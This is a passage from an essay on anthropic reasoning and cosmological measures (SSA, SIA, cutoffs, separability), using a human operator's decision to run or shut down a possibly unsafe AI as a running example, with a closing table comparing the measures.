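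Suppose one theory predicts ten observers and another predicts a thousand. Someone who starts out not knowing her place among them and then learns that she is early should make the same kind of update. If she starts with equal confidence in both theories, she ends up 1 percent confident that there will be a thousand observers, and running the AI is worth −18.8. If a fair coin within one theory decides the number, she ends up 50 percent confident that there will be a thousand, and running the AI is worth +40. Azhar and colleagues leave the Doomsday argument itself for later work. Part of the difficulty is that real people have always known when they live. To use such old evidence, the researchers suggest imagining what would have been reasonable to believe before anyone had it, but they concede that people will disagree about this.

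### Why treat yourself as typical

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object to this approach. They say nobody picked us at random, so we commit a "selection fallacy" if we reason as though someone had. Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which a laboratory replaces a sleeping man with five identical clones. Each clone has a creation number from 1 to 5, which is the order in which the laboratory made him, and a second number from 1 to 5 that the laboratory assigned at random. He doesn't know either number. He can bet on each, losing $1 if he is wrong and winning $10 if he is right.

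The laboratory then repeats the process with every clone. After 100 rounds, 99.77 percent of the clones have made money from bets on the creation number, even though chance played no part in assigning it. The same percentage have made money from bets on the random number. If the laboratory labelled the two lists of past numbers X and Y, the clones couldn't tell which was which. Azhar and colleagues conclude that not knowing who you are should be treated like not knowing how a die landed.

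They also argue that the share of observers who reach correct conclusions is highest, on average, when observers treat themselves as typical. This is convincing when everyone is trying to learn the same fact and every mistake does equal harm. A shutdown decision may not meet these conditions, since ten operators who share one AI prevent only one disaster even if all ten guess correctly.

The same point limits how much Boltzmann brains matter to the decision. Azhar and colleagues reject theories on which such brains vastly outnumber ordinary people with the same beliefs. They do so because science would be useless if the theories were true, since a brain formed by chance can't trust its memories. They don't claim to know that the theories are false. An operator can decide without settling this. Suppose only one in a billion observers with her evidence is an ordinary operator, and the rest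 have no working switch. The expected value of running the system then falls from 4.5 to 4.5 billionths, but it is still positive, and the expected value of every other option shrinks by the same factor.

### Splitting the difference in infinite worlds

For infinite worlds, Dorr and Arntzenius start by counting observers in ever larger spheres, much as expansionists count value. The rule applies only if every starting point gives the same proportion and observers travel no more than some limited distance in their lives. If the rooms in Olum's machine stand in a row in order of creation, the machine breaks the second condition, because it has to bring together people from hours N and 2N, and the distance between them grows without limit as N increases. The conflict between Olum's axioms therefore doesn't arise for operators who stay near their own machines in ordinary, evenly filled space.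 But the rule has no useful equivalent in relativistic spacetime, including under eternal inflation.

They recommend a weighted average when several simple rules disagree, with more weight on the simpler rules. In one example, houses stand 100 metres apart on the western half of an endless road and 10 kilometres apart on the eastern half. If you count the houses within equal distances to the east and west, the probability that you live in the west is 100/101, but if you count equal numbers of houses on each side, it is 1/2. They think a reasonable person would choose a probability in between.

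For the card machine, this means averaging the 1/3 from the groups of three and the 1/2 from the pairs. With equal weights, the probability of a safe AI is 5/12, and running it is worth about +0.08. These values are the same at 12:00 and 12:30, so nobody can charge the operator for changing her mind. But she gives up agreement with the others in her group at both times. In a group of three, the operators' probabilities add up to 5/4, although they all know that exactly one of their AIs is safe. The decision also depends on the weights. Running the AI has a positive value only if the pairs get more than 40 percent of the weight, and it is hard to say exactly how much simpler one grouping is than the other.

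Our observations can sometimes settle which measure deserves more weight, as when they made the simple proper-time cutoff irrelevant. Dorr and Arntzenius think cosmologists already work this way, and they see no need for a further fact about which measure is correct. They also deny that the measure problem is a reason to disbelieve in infinite universes. Testing measures against observations can't help the operator with the card much, because only seeing the card's colour would help her choose between 1/3 and 1/2, and once she has seen it she no longer needs a measure.

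### Regions that no option affects

Separability can fail because of an operator's values as well as her probabilities. Suppose she values average welfare, and running an AI would allow 1,000 more people to live at a welfare level of 5. Adding them raises the average over everyone if a million people in the past lived at level 3, but lowers it if those people lived at level 7, even though nothing anyone does now will change those past lives. Bounded utility has the same weakness, since 1,000 units of welfare in other galaxies were enough to change the recommendation from running to shutdown.

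SSA violates separability through the reference class. In the ten-operator example, the 98 bystanders reversed the decision, although the AI couldn't affect them. Cutoffs in time also violate separability, because the discount on delayed harm depends on how fast the number of operators grows elsewhere.

There are two good reasons not to apply the demand too strictly. First, distant events can be evidence. If astronomers discovered that a thousand civilisations had run similar AIs and most had destroyed themselves, an operator should take that very seriously. Separability allows this if the discovery affects her estimate of what her own AI will do. Second, some reasonable values depend on what exists elsewhere. Someone who wants intelligent life to survive somewhere should take a risk of human extinction more seriously if we are alone than if the galaxy has many other civilisations. Parfit's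 objection is strongest when the value at stake is the welfare of particular people, which doesn't depend on how others live.

Separability also needs an account of what an option affects. On the policy view, an operator's choice determines what her distant copies do, so their regions count as affected. A causal decision theorist would not count those regions. Two people who accept separability can therefore disagree about whether an AI on the other side of the universe matters to the decision.

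### How the measures compare

Only some of the results in the table come from published tests of Olum's axioms or of the experiment with two readings. The others follow from the examples above and from how each method assigns weights.

| Method | Stable beliefs | Local odds | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | Passes in finite worlds | Fails once you know your place | Fails, because bystanders count |
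| SIA | Passes in finite worlds | Fails until you know your place | Passes if duplicates without a working switch count as controlling nothing |
| Policy view, total welfare | Passes in finite worlds | Passes | Passes |
| Policy view, bounded welfare or an average over everyone | Passes in finite worlds | Passes | Fails |
| Proper-time cutoff | Fails unless time ends | Passes only for experiments of fixed length | Fails |
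| Scale-factor cutoff | Fails unless time ends | Fails | Fails |
| Causal patch or diamond | Fails unless time ends | Passes unless walls shield the experiment | Fails for delayed harm |
| Pocket-based measures | Pass in simple cases | Should pass, since they never cut an experiment short | Depends on the weights of the pockets |
| Description-length weighting | Passes if each life keeps one weight | Passes only roughly, since the choice of machine can favour one outcome | Can fail if distant landmarks make some places easier to describe |

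The policy view with total welfare does best because it leaves the ordinary chances unchanged and doesn't require working out which observer the operator is. But it passes only where the totals are well defined, and they aren't for the endless card machine.

If an operator insists on all three demands, she can't lose money just because a clock reading changes, and no developer can make an AI look safer by promising to create more observers. Those are good reasons to distrust any measure that overrules a laboratory test. But Olum's proof rules out a general principle that every acceptable measure must produce stable beliefs and give the same answer to people who have shared their evidence. An operator who rejects a measure just because it fails one of these demands may have to reject every measure for an infinite universe, including the one she would use instead.
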